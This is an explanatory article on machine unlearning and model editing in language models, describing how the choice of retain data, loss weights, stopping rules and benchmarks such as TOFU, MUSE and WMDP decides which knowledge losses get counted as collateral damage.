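# How the choice of retain data decides which losses count in machine unlearning and model editing

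## Unlearning, editing and the data meant to be left intact

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as though it had never learned some part of what it learned. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a particular fact in a trained model, such as the name of a country's head of government, without retraining the model. Most current work on both concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Both are meant to leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose data to represent that knowledge, whether to preserve it or to check that a method has preserved it.

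The condition is hard to meet because a model has no records to delete. Training turns text into billions of numerical parameters, and no single parameter holds a document or a fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an engineer can find an entry and erase it. In a model, engineers can only shift parameters that also serve other purposes, so removing one thing tends to disturb others. The unintended loss of knowledge or ability is usually called collateral damage.

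### Why people want models to forget

Privacy was the first motivation for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering the trained model as well as the stored data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still in dispute. Destroying a whole model because one person asked would be extreme, so researchers looked for a narrower remedy. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum brought data protection authorities and technical experts together to discuss how far anyone can "remove" information from a language model (*Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable*, 2025).

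Unlearning was next proposed for copyright, and then for safety. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes unlearning as a proposal first made for privacy and copyright, which researchers later extended to capabilities that could help someone make explosives or biological weapons. It also warns of side effects on knowledge worth having. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) adds biased reasoning, toxic responses and hidden backdoors to the list of things developers might want to remove. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) deals with a more mundane use, removing deprecated software interfaces, which are commands that their maintainers have retired but that a model trained on older code still produces.

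Model editing is mainly used to correct outdated or wrong facts. Some privacy laws, including Virginia's, require companies to correct personal data as well as delete it, so editing also has a legal use. An edit replaces an old answer with a new one, but it does not undo the effect of the text from which the model learned the old answer. Its success depends partly on what editing researchers call locality, the requirement that unrelated facts stay unchanged.

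### What "everything else" means on paper

Let D be all the training data. The forget set, D_f, is the part of D whose influence somebody wants removed, and the retain set, D_r = D \ D_f, is the rest of D. If A is the training procedure, the original model is A(D). *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard definition of exact unlearning as arriving at A(D_r), the model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. This model is the retraining reference, which many papers call the gold standard.

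Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", therefore state the definition in terms of probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of models it produces equals the distribution that retraining on D_r produces. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions is no more than a chosen tolerance. Researchers may measure that distance on the parameters or on the model's answers. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

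Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can reliably tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

Under this definition, nobody has to decide what deserves protection. The retain set is the training data minus the forget set, and the unlearned model should keep whatever a model retrained on the retain set would have, even if the result is unwelcome. Yoon and colleagues consider a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by another company's system and must now unlearn it. If a model retrained without that material is worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model should be worse too, and the loss does not count as collateral damage. Conversely, if a fact from the forget set also appears in data the developer may lawfully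 use, the retrained model can still give it, and the unlearned model should be able to as well.

Choosing the forget set requires judgment. Bogen and colleagues point out that when a person asks a company to delete their photographs, someone must decide whether to include family pictures or pictures where the person is in the background. But once the forget set is chosen, the formal account leaves no further choice about what to retain.

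### Why a sample has to do

In small experiments, researchers build the reference model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes training a separate one from scratch for each division into forget and retain data, then comparing every unlearning method with it. This is infeasible for a large language model. Lizzo and Heck call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of parameters, and thousands of deletion requests could arrive under laws that allow only weeks for a reply.

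The full retain set is nearly as impractical to use. Developers often withhold the original training corpus or disclose only part of it, so a researcher who downloads a model usually does not know what D_r contains. Even for a developer who has the corpus, a single pass over everything outside the forget set would take about as much compute as training the model again.

So researchers use a sample. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses m′ retain examples, far fewer than the m training examples. Researchers also call this sample the retain set, and in work on language models the term nearly always means the sample. The change of meaning is easy to miss. Removing D_f from D fully determines D \ D_f, but someone has to choose where a sample comes from and what it leaves out.

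What is left out of the retain set can matter a great deal. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observe that a forget set is finite while the knowledge to be kept "cannot be enumerated", and conclude, "The retain set thus defines the effective forget set." In one test, they used six methods to make a small Llama model unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster. The word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget data. They then asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in that word. The original model correctly answered L, but five of the six methods left a model that gave a wrong answer or gibberish. The unlearning was not meant to remove the word's spelling, but no example in the retain set marked it as something to keep.

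### A capability has no list of documents

The right result of unlearning a record is a model retrained without it, which researchers approximate because retraining is too expensive. For a capability, it is unclear what the right result would be.

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. To construct a retraining reference, someone must first decide which documents gave the model that ability. They might be the papers on reconstructing viruses from genetic sequences, all of virology, or most of molecular biology. Each choice produces a different retrained model, which is a valid reference for that choice. A model retrained after removing the narrowest set could probably still answer a question about how vaccines work, but one retrained after removing the widest might not. Bogen and colleagues point out that formulas for toxic molecules can be derived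 from an ordinary high-school chemistry curriculum, yet removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would be far too broad. They describe the choice of boundary as involving "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs".

Carefully removing data may also fail to remove the ability. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, but it can still produce images closely resembling Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own snapshots of the character. Because models generalize, a list of offending documents is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do without them.

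Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining. They would use other terms (suppression, editing, alignment) where the target is a policy about what a model should do. A request to make a model "forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions, and the training data does not determine which. They add that tests of what a model retains "encode application-dependent choices" about what counts as useful.

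Some researchers object to Yoon and colleagues that "making the model forget X" is a natural description of policy-driven removal. Yoon and colleagues accept that such work is valuable and object only to the guarantee the word seems to imply. Other researchers say that a definition based on retraining is useless when nobody can retrain. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available proxy, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the disputed data was added, and stating what it approximates. That is a good answer for records, but it helps much less with capabilities, because they lack an agreed forget set and more computing power can't supply one. Yoon and colleagues would also keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers tie it to specific guarantees. Some such compromise is probably the best they can hope for, since most of the field still uses the word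 for both problems.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes another ideal, in which removal is complete if restoring a capability would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. This is a demanding standard for removing the capability, but it doesn't limit what else the model may lose in the process.

### Where researchers choose the stand-in

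Without a reference that defines what should survive unlearning or editing, researchers have to define it through the stand-in data they choose as the training data, the neighbor set and the utility benchmark.

Many methods add a retain loss during training, which penalizes changes in the model's behavior on the retain set. This gives some protection to knowledge that is in the retain set or similar to it.

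A neighbor set tests knowledge that is close to the forget set but should survive the removal. For example, Peleg and colleagues ask about the first flight of the shuttle Challenger and about the later Columbia disaster. For hazardous subjects, the equivalent is a set of boundary questions, which are safe but expert-level questions on adjacent topics. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a language model to write 100 for biology and 100 for cybersecurity, and treats a marked fall in accuracy on them as a fault.

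The utility benchmark is a general test meant to show that the model is still useful. The common choice is MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *ICCU* (2026), like many other papers, uses it for "detecting collateral damage".

A piece of knowledge that none of these data reach can disappear without changing any reported number.

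### The virology student

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used a method they named RMU to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. Their forget set for biology came from research papers behind the hazardous questions they had written. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also built a retain set specific to biology, but RMU worked better when the retained text was unlike the forgotten text, since similar text risked teaching the hazardous material back.

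The removal succeeded by the main measures. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while average MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But when Li and colleagues broke down the MMLU scores by subject, they reported that the method "unlearns too much" because it had also removed knowledge of introductory virology and introductory computer security. They called for more precise methods. The student now has a poor tutor in the one subject that matters this term, though average MMLU accuracy fell by only one point. Wikitext and MMLU are still used together. As recently as November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) took Wikitext as its retain set "to preserve general knowledge" and measured utility by average MMLU accuracy.

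A value judgment can reasonably be said to lie behind the student's loss, if the term means only a ranking of losses by how much they worsen the results on the retain loss, the neighbor set and the utility benchmark. Suppose two unlearned models differ only in that one has lost a piece of knowledge the other has kept. If both models get the same results on all three measures, losing that knowledge counts for nothing. If losing one piece of knowledge worsens the results more than losing another, the first loss counts as worse. This ranking follows from the choice of data, whether or not the people who chose the data had it in mind, and it may be quite defensible. It doesn't predict damage, since knowledge that counts for nothing may still survive, depending on the method and the model.

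Li and colleagues also made some deliberate choices. They included research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, in the knowledge to be removed. They acknowledged its benefits for gene therapy but thought that wide public access to it had little value and could do harm. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They gave reasons for both decisions, which a reader can dispute, but none for giving little weight to introductory virology. General biology was on their own list of things to preserve, and the loss of introductory virology counted for little because they used Wikitext as retain data and averaged scores over 57 subjects.

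## How the retain term in training decides what is protected

The model that lost introductory virology kept nearly everything else that MMLU tests. Such a lopsided result follows from what the training minimizes, which in most unlearning methods is a sum of two parts:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and L_retain, the retain loss, rises as the model gets worse at the retain set or merely changes on it. The researcher picks the weight λ. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in this form with λ equal to 1.

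Researchers commonly use one of two retain losses. The simpler is the ordinary training loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the retain text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new model's predictions π_θ have moved from the original predictions π_0:

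L_retain = average over retain prompts x of KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_0(·|x) ).

The KL version is zero when the two models make the same predictions, so it preserves the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge. The ordinary loss can make the model better at predicting the retain text than the original was. Both are averaged over only the retain set, which is often small. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for the methods it compares on four benchmarks.

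### What the common methods do with the retain set

Gradient ascent takes L_forget to be the average log-probability of the forget text. Minimizing it makes that text steadily less likely, with no stopping point, because a log-probability has no lower limit. When Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B in *RA²*, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 27.0%, close to guessing. With a retain loss added, it fell only to 50.8%. That figure overstates how much ability was kept, since both models produced only gibberish when they had to write answers to harmless questions with hazardous material in the prompt.

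Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a gentler forget loss,

L_forget = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −β · log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ] ),

where y is the unwanted answer to prompt x, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Once y has become much less likely than it was in the original model, the loss is nearly flat and the push fades. NPO's designers meant it to work without retain data, but as Yang and colleagues note, researchers often add a KL retain loss anyway to stop the model from losing general knowledge.

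RMU, the method behind the virology result, acts on the activations of a chosen layer, which are the numbers that layer passes to the next. It steers them toward random directions on forget text and holds them to their original values on retain text.

Weight divergence regularization has no forget loss. It trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters as far as possible from where they started. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested it alongside RMU and a variant of gradient ascent. The experimenters use the forget data only to check how much the model has forgotten and decide when to stop. Peleg and colleagues' remark that the retain set defines the effective forget set, usually a warning about side effects, is a literal description of this algorithm.

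### Two exchange rates

λ acts as a price. A small change to the parameters lowers L only if the fall in L_forget is greater than λ times the rise in L_retain. With λ at 10, training accepts one unit of retain loss only in return for more than ten units of forgetting.

Ling and colleagues varied this penalty while keeping the rest of their method, RA², fixed. Unlike RMU, RA² pulls the activations for forget text toward the nearest activations that retain text produces, so the retain set both provides the target for those activations and limits how the model changes. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent. The last column is accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions when a hazardous question precedes them in the prompt.

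| λ | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| 0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| 80 | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| 260 | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |

Raising λ from 80 to 260 adds 1.3 points of MMLU and reduces forgetting by 2 points, but it also raises the last column by almost 14 points. A researcher tuning λ on MMLU and forgetting alone could reasonably settle on 80, and would lose a good deal that ordinary MMLU does not measure.

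Ling and colleagues observed the loss in that column in an RMU model. The model could say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but when they put a preface mentioning biosecurity before the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa". The retain loss had kept the model's behavior stable on Wikipedia text, which rarely resembles a biosecurity review.

The value of λ doesn't measure how much the retained knowledge is worth, because the retain and forget losses have different units and their scale varies from model to model. Ling and colleagues weighted the retain loss 26,000 times as heavily as the forget loss for Zephyr-7B, but only 1.3 times as heavily for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. This difference presumably doesn't reflect how much they valued each model's knowledge. They chose the weights that worked, and which weights work depends on the tests used to judge them.

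Deciding when to stop sets another exchange rate, which papers often leave unstated. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, used gradient ascent, with no retain loss, to remove five facts about each of 20 invented authors. They tracked the probability the model gave to the correct answers:

| Training step | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
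| 24 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 36 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

Between steps 12 and 24, forgetting rose by about 2.6 points for each point lost on the facts the model was meant to keep. Between steps 36 and 48, that ratio fell to 1.4. Someone who publishes the model from step 48 rather than step 24 has accepted the worse ratio, whatever the value of λ.

Wybitul and colleagues, who wanted to remove knowledge of biology, stopped when the model's loss on biology articles slightly exceeded that of a model trained without those articles. They argue that any further rise in loss reflects damage to the model rather than further removal of biology. This stopping rule is better than the ones most researchers can use, but it requires training such a reference model. Wybitul and colleagues could do this because their models had only 254 million parameters.

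### How an update reaches an example nobody listed

The effect of an update on any particular piece of knowledge can be estimated with one line of calculus. Take an example x, which may or may not be in the retain set. Let ℓ_x(θ) be the model's loss on it and g_x the gradient of that loss, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. If training changes the parameters by a small step Δ, then to first order

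ℓ_x(θ + Δ) − ℓ_x(θ) ≈ ⟨g_x, Δ⟩.

The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, the step is Δ = η(g_f − λg_r), where η is the learning rate and g_f and g_r are the average gradients of the forget and retain sets. Substituting gives

change in ℓ_x ≈ η⟨g_x, g_f⟩ − ηλ⟨g_x, g_r⟩.

The term with g_f is the harm to x, and the term with g_r is the protection. How much protection x gets depends on how closely its gradient aligns with the retain set's average gradient. If the two are perpendicular, x gets none, however large λ is. A KL retain loss, by contrast, has no effect at the first step, because its gradient is zero while the new and original models are identical. It takes effect only after the model's outputs on retain examples have changed, and it responds only to those changes.

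Kim and colleagues use the formula without the retain term as a diagnostic for a single step. They use it to predict which sets of examples an update will hurt and in what order, and they recompute it as training goes on.

A toy case, given purely as an illustration, makes the consequence plain. Suppose a model has three parameters, and four kinds of question have these gradients, each of length one:

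- hazardous questions, f = (1, 0, 0)
- general trivia, a = (0, 0, 1)
- introductory virology, b = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- a group of questions that nobody thought to list, c = (0.6, −0.8, 0)

Gradient ascent along f raises the loss on f by 1, on b by 0.8 and on c by 0.6. The loss on a, the trivia, is unchanged because ⟨a, f⟩ = 0, so a utility benchmark made of trivia shows no damage.

Now suppose the researcher notices the damage to virology and decides to prevent it completely. Subtracting from f its component along b gives the update

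f − ⟨f, b⟩b = (1, 0, 0) − 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.36, −0.48, 0).

This update does no harm to b, but it raises the loss on f by only 0.36. To forget as much as before, the researcher must take a step 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 times as long. The longer step still does no harm to b, but it increases the harm to c from 0.6 to 1.67.

A retain loss does the same thing, but as a matter of degree. The next table shows the harm for each choice of retain data, rescaled so that the harm to the hazardous questions is 1.

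| Retain data | λ | Trivia | Virology | Unlisted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Trivia | 0.8 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Virology | 0.4 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Virology | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |

Retaining trivia makes the model better at trivia but doesn't protect any other group. Retaining virology shifts the harm onto the unlisted group. Because f = 0.8b + 0.6c in this example, any update that harms f by 1 must satisfy 0.8 × (harm to b) + 0.6 × (harm to c) = 1. The choice of retain data therefore moves the harm between b and c, but can't make both harms zero. If the researcher lists both groups and forbids harm to either, no allowed update forgets anything.

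The example uses numbers chosen to make the conflict total. If f also had a component in a fourth direction that no other question used, an update along that direction would make the model forget the hazardous material without affecting its other answers. Real models have billions of parameters and may well have such spare directions, but how much they can forget this way is an empirical question.

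There is good evidence that harm falls mainly on examples close to the forget set, as the formula predicts. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves this for gradient ascent in linear regression, where the unlearned model differs from a retrained one mainly on the points most aligned with the forgotten point. In language models, *GONE* (2026) reports that answer probability after unlearning differs by 10% between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forget targets and the quarter least similar. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern and responds by sampling nearby retain examples more often during training. This is sensible, but it can only change the emphasis among examples already in the retain set, and it depends on how one defines closeness.

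### More of the same text

If the direction of g_r matters, adding more text of the same kind should make little difference. Ling and colleagues ran a relevant test, cutting a set of 500 Wikitext examples to 250, 100, 50 and 25 while keeping the total number of presentations the same. With 25 examples, the model therefore saw each passage 20 times as often as with 500.

As the retain set shrank, MMLU accuracy was 56.6%, 52.9%, 55.9%, 54.9% and 56.0%, so 25 encyclopedia passages protected the general score about as well as 500 did. Accuracy on MMLU questions placed after a hazardous one rose from 41.8% with 500 examples to 51.8% with 25. Ling and colleagues give no forgetting scores for the smaller sets, though, so weaker removal may explain some of that gain.

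The retain data still matter, since with λ at 0 the same method left a model that performed at chance. But the result suggests that a large retain set is not evidence of broad protection. A more interesting experiment would replace the 25 encyclopedia passages with 25 from a virology textbook. Every subset here came from Wikitext, so we can't tell from this experiment how that would turn out.

### Forbidding harm instead of pricing it

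Some methods replace the retain loss with a hard constraint, like the projection in the toy example. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents one for subjects where harmless and hazardous questions look very similar. Knowledge-editing researchers use a related projection.

The procedure starts with 2,076 harmless calibration queries, each written as the counterpart of a hazardous one. Ronchetti runs them through the model and records the activation vector h that enters a given layer at every token. Averaging the matrices hhᵀ over all tokens shows which directions these vectors mostly lie in. The method keeps the smallest number of directions that together account for a share τ of the total, typically 95%, and makes them the columns of a matrix V. The projector P = I − VVᵀ removes the part of any vector that lies along those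 directions.

Training proceeds by gradient ascent on hazardous text, but every update to the layer's weights W must have the form ΔW·P. If an activation lies in the span of V, it can be written h = Vc for some vector of coefficients c, and because VᵀV = I,

P h = Vc − V(VᵀV)c = 0, so (W + ΔW·P)h = Wh.

The layer's response to h is exactly what it was before, however long the training runs. No retain loss can offer that.

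If an activation lies outside the span, a part of it, h⊥, remains after the projection, and the update changes the layer's output by ΔW·h⊥. For the calibration tokens, the choice of τ limits the average squared length of h⊥ to 5% of that of the full activation. There is no such limit for questions about other things. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the directions protected with 100 calibration queries took up 8% of the dimensions. Ronchetti counts the other 92% as available for unlearning, but nothing in those dimensions is guaranteed to be preserved.

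Despite the guarantee, unlearning reduced the MMLU accuracy of Granite-4.2-3B, one of the four small open models in the study, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Its "boundary accuracy" on held-out harmless queries rose slightly, from 99.6% to 99.8%. The two results differ partly because boundary accuracy measures how often the model complies with harmless queries, whether or not its answers are correct. But the drop in MMLU accuracy would also be expected if much of the model's general knowledge lay outside the span of the calibration queries.

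Ronchetti criticizes earlier projection methods for taking their protected directions from general web text, which does not protect harmless questions that are close to hazardous ones. This criticism seems right, and the Granite result looks like the same problem in reverse.

The other models fared better on MMLU, but they also forgot less. On Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU accuracy fell by about one point, and compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers the model toward refusing.

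The hard constraint still involves a tradeoff between forgetting and retention, but τ now sets it instead of λ. Raising τ to 99% protected more directions and brought Granite's MMLU accuracy back up to 43.3%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 28.1% to 33.3%.

### How much the model itself matters

The toy example left open whether real models have spare directions along which they can forget with little damage to what they should keep. Researchers have long suspected that forgetting is more damaging when the model uses the same internal structure for the material to remove and the material to keep, which they call entanglement. Earlier tests varied the data or the algorithm and kept the model fixed, whereas Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and kept the data and algorithm fixed.

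They trained six small models on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed an adjacent group. The models also trained on these articles, but the unlearning stage used them only for testing. The remaining articles were the retain set. To separate biology from the other subjects within the models, they reserved a few parameters in each layer and let biology articles update only those. They switched the reserved parameters off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. The share of training steps that used this method varied across the six models, from 0% to 100%.

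Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from all six models, using the same data and the same three methods, and compared the damage at an equal level of forgetting. With the gradient-ascent variant and with RMU, the rise in loss on retained articles was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With weight divergence regularization, it was 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. The models ranked the same way on damage to the adjacent articles for the other two methods, but showed no clear order for RMU, which did very little damage to those articles.

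This is the most direct evidence so far that some collateral damage comes from the way a model stores its knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed the models in other ways, and 254 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The result is encouraging for a developer who can plan ahead, because better separation makes the conflict in the toy example less severe.

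Someone still has to draw a boundary with this training method. Before training, an automatic topic classifier decided which articles counted as biology, and it left medicine out. The training separated biology from medicine and other adjacent subjects only about two-thirds as well as it separated biology from everything else. The unlearning methods never trained on the adjacent articles, which suffered more spillover than the retained ones.

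### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

The forget set also affects how much the retain set has to protect. A person who wants a company to delete their personal details can't see which ones the model has memorized, so they would naturally list them all. Kim and colleagues simulated such a request by adding to the forget set, for each invented author, five facts that the model had never seen.

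With the longer list, the model gave the memorized facts a probability of 0.35 after 48 steps, about the same as the 0.33 it gave with the shorter list. But the probability of the facts to be kept had fallen to 0.44, compared with 0.67 before. Inner products between the gradients account for this drop. The gradient of a memorized fact was largely specific to its author and overlapped little with the gradients of retained facts. A fact the model had never learned gave the update nothing specific to erase, and its gradient overlapped broadly with everything else.

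The experiment used invented people and no retain loss, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. The effect could matter well beyond privacy. A forget set of research papers, like the one Li and colleagues used for biology, probably contains a lot that a model of 7 billion parameters never learned. Kim and colleagues propose testing the model first and building the forget set from what it has learned.

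### Methods without a retain set

Several recent methods avoid the difficulty of choosing retain data by using none. The papers present this mainly as a practical advantage, since good retain data are hard to find. Two of these methods still involve a choice about what to protect, but in another form.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) train on the forget set alone in *SHRED*. For each passage, they look up the probability the original model gives each token and mark the least probable tokens, usually half, as the ones to forget. These tend to be names, dates and technical terms. They then use KL divergence to train the new model to match the original model's predictions, with the memorized token removed at each marked position and the predictions unchanged everywhere else.

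Hu and colleagues call the unmarked positions an "implicit retain set". In effect, the method still computes the KL retain loss, but on the predictable tokens in the forget text, which are mostly punctuation, grammar and stock phrases. A rare technical term is marked for forgetting whether or not it is dangerous. The share of marked tokens controls the trade-off between forgetting and utility, as λ does. At 10% the model forgets little and keeps most of its utility, while at 100% it forgets the most and loses the most utility.

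As one would expect, the losses fall on the knowledge closest to what is removed. In TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, the authors to be kept stand for that knowledge, and the probability of correct answers about them fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Over the same run, answers about real authors improved from 0.07 to 0.25 and answers about world facts from 0.02 to 0.11, because training on the invented authors had crowded out this knowledge and SHRED partly undid the effect. The overall utility score rose from 0.63 to 0.66. It is a harmonic mean, in which small numbers weigh heavily, so gains from a very low base can outweigh a large loss elsewhere.

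CURaTE, the method of Bae and colleagues, doesn't change the language model's weights, so no knowledge disappears from them. A separate, much smaller model turns each forget request into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and the system stores it. When a user sends a prompt, the system embeds that too and finds the most similar stored request. If the similarity reaches a threshold δ, the system refuses. Otherwise, the language model answers as usual. In one test, storing a batch of requests from three people took 0.04 seconds on average.

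The embedding model determines which answers users lose. Bae and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions, and it learned to place paraphrases close together and to keep "hard negatives", questions worded alike but different in meaning, apart. They did not use any benchmark's retain set, but the hard negatives serve much of the same purpose, since the system learns from them which similar-looking questions it should still answer. When Bae and colleagues replaced the hard negatives with randomly chosen questions, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 90% to 58%.

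Even the full version rejects some harmless questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the score on harmless questions resembling the forget requests fell from 0.70 to 0.59. On TOFU, the equivalent score hardly changed, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the subject.

It can also only grow as requests accumulate, because each stored request adds prompts that trigger a refusal and removes none. In the TruthfulQA experiment, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell from 82.6% to 82.3%, 81.9% and then 81.5% over three rounds of requests. These losses are small, and unlike losses from retraining the weights, they can be reversed by deleting a stored request, though the operator would first have to find out which harmless questions the system was refusing.

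## What current unlearning benchmarks protect

Researchers who propose an unlearning method usually take at least some of their retain data and tests from a public benchmark. The benchmark sets what the model must forget and how to score what it keeps, and often supplies the retain text. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the benchmarks in common use, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on the same three. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. A fourth benchmark, RWKU, is unusual in supplying no retain text.

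All four benchmarks appeared between January and July 2024, and the choices their teams made still determine much of what a new method has to preserve. The table lists those choices, with MUSE split into its two tasks.

| Benchmark | To be forgotten | Retain text for training | Tests of what is kept | Reason given | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Questions about the other invented authors | Those questions, real authors, world facts | Tests at three distances show how precise the removal is | Anything but short factual answers |
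| MUSE News | Some BBC articles | Other BBC articles | Questions about the retained articles | Capabilities are expensive to train | Anything outside the retained articles |
| MUSE Books | The Harry Potter novels | A Harry Potter fan wiki | Questions about the wiki | Related knowledge should survive | Anything outside the wiki, including other fiction |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks | Wikitext | MMLU and a conversation test | Retain text close to the forget text teaches it back | Harmless expert knowledge in both fields, apart from a few MMLU subjects |
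| RWKU | 200 famous people | None | Linked people and things, plus five general abilities | A small retain text can skew the model | Obscure people and things linked to the target |

### TOFU: invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* from invented facts so that they would know exactly where a model had learned each one. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, giving already trained models a short extra round of training. Anyone can repeat that round without the forget set, so TOFU offers a low-compute version of the retraining reference, which is impractical to produce in most real cases.

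Each invented author stands for a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Maini and colleagues expect people like this to use a right to be forgotten. They doubt that making a model forget a former president would mean much, since a former president is a public figure who appears in countless documents.

They test what survives at three distances from the forget set, using the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. They included real authors because they expected damage to spread to neighboring concepts. On each set they measure the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, and a quantity they call the truth ratio:

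R = [average over wrong answers â of P(â|q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|).

Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and |·| is the number of tokens, used to avoid penalizing long answers. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers for each question by changing the facts but keeping the sentence form. On the three sets of knowledge to be kept, the score is max(0, 1 − R). A model scores zero if it assigns the wrong answers the same probability as the right one, even if it can still reproduce the sentence it memorized.

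This evaluation tests facts carefully but tests nothing else, so a model could lose the ability to write working code and keep its TOFU utility score. The retain data are also very uniform, because GPT-4 wrote every biography from the same list of attributes, including birthplace, year of birth, genre, awards and the parents' professions. A retain loss on these questions protects knowledge with the same form as the forgotten knowledge. It gives little evidence of how an unlearning method would affect the more varied knowledge a real model has about a real person's town, employer or relatives.

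TOFU also has only one retain set for each level of difficulty, so a method can train on the questions that will later test it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) avoids this by holding out 400 of the retain questions for evaluation, on the grounds that in practice nobody can go through all the data to be kept. This test is stricter, but the 400 questions come from the same template as the rest.

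### MUSE: news articles and novels

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented facts and lists six things that people want from unlearning. Data owners want a model that cannot reproduce their text, cannot answer questions about it and gives no sign of having trained on it. Companies that run models want to preserve the model's utility, handle large removal requests and handle many requests in a row.

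In their overview, Lee and colleagues describe the goal of preserving utility in terms of "general tasks", but they measure it only on the retain text. GPT-4 wrote questions about excerpts of that text, and the utility score is the average overlap in wording between the model's answers and the correct ones. For the News task, the retain and forget texts are two random selections from the same pool of BBC articles published after August 2023. A model could therefore lose the ability to do arithmetic without lowering its score, as long as it remembered the retained news.

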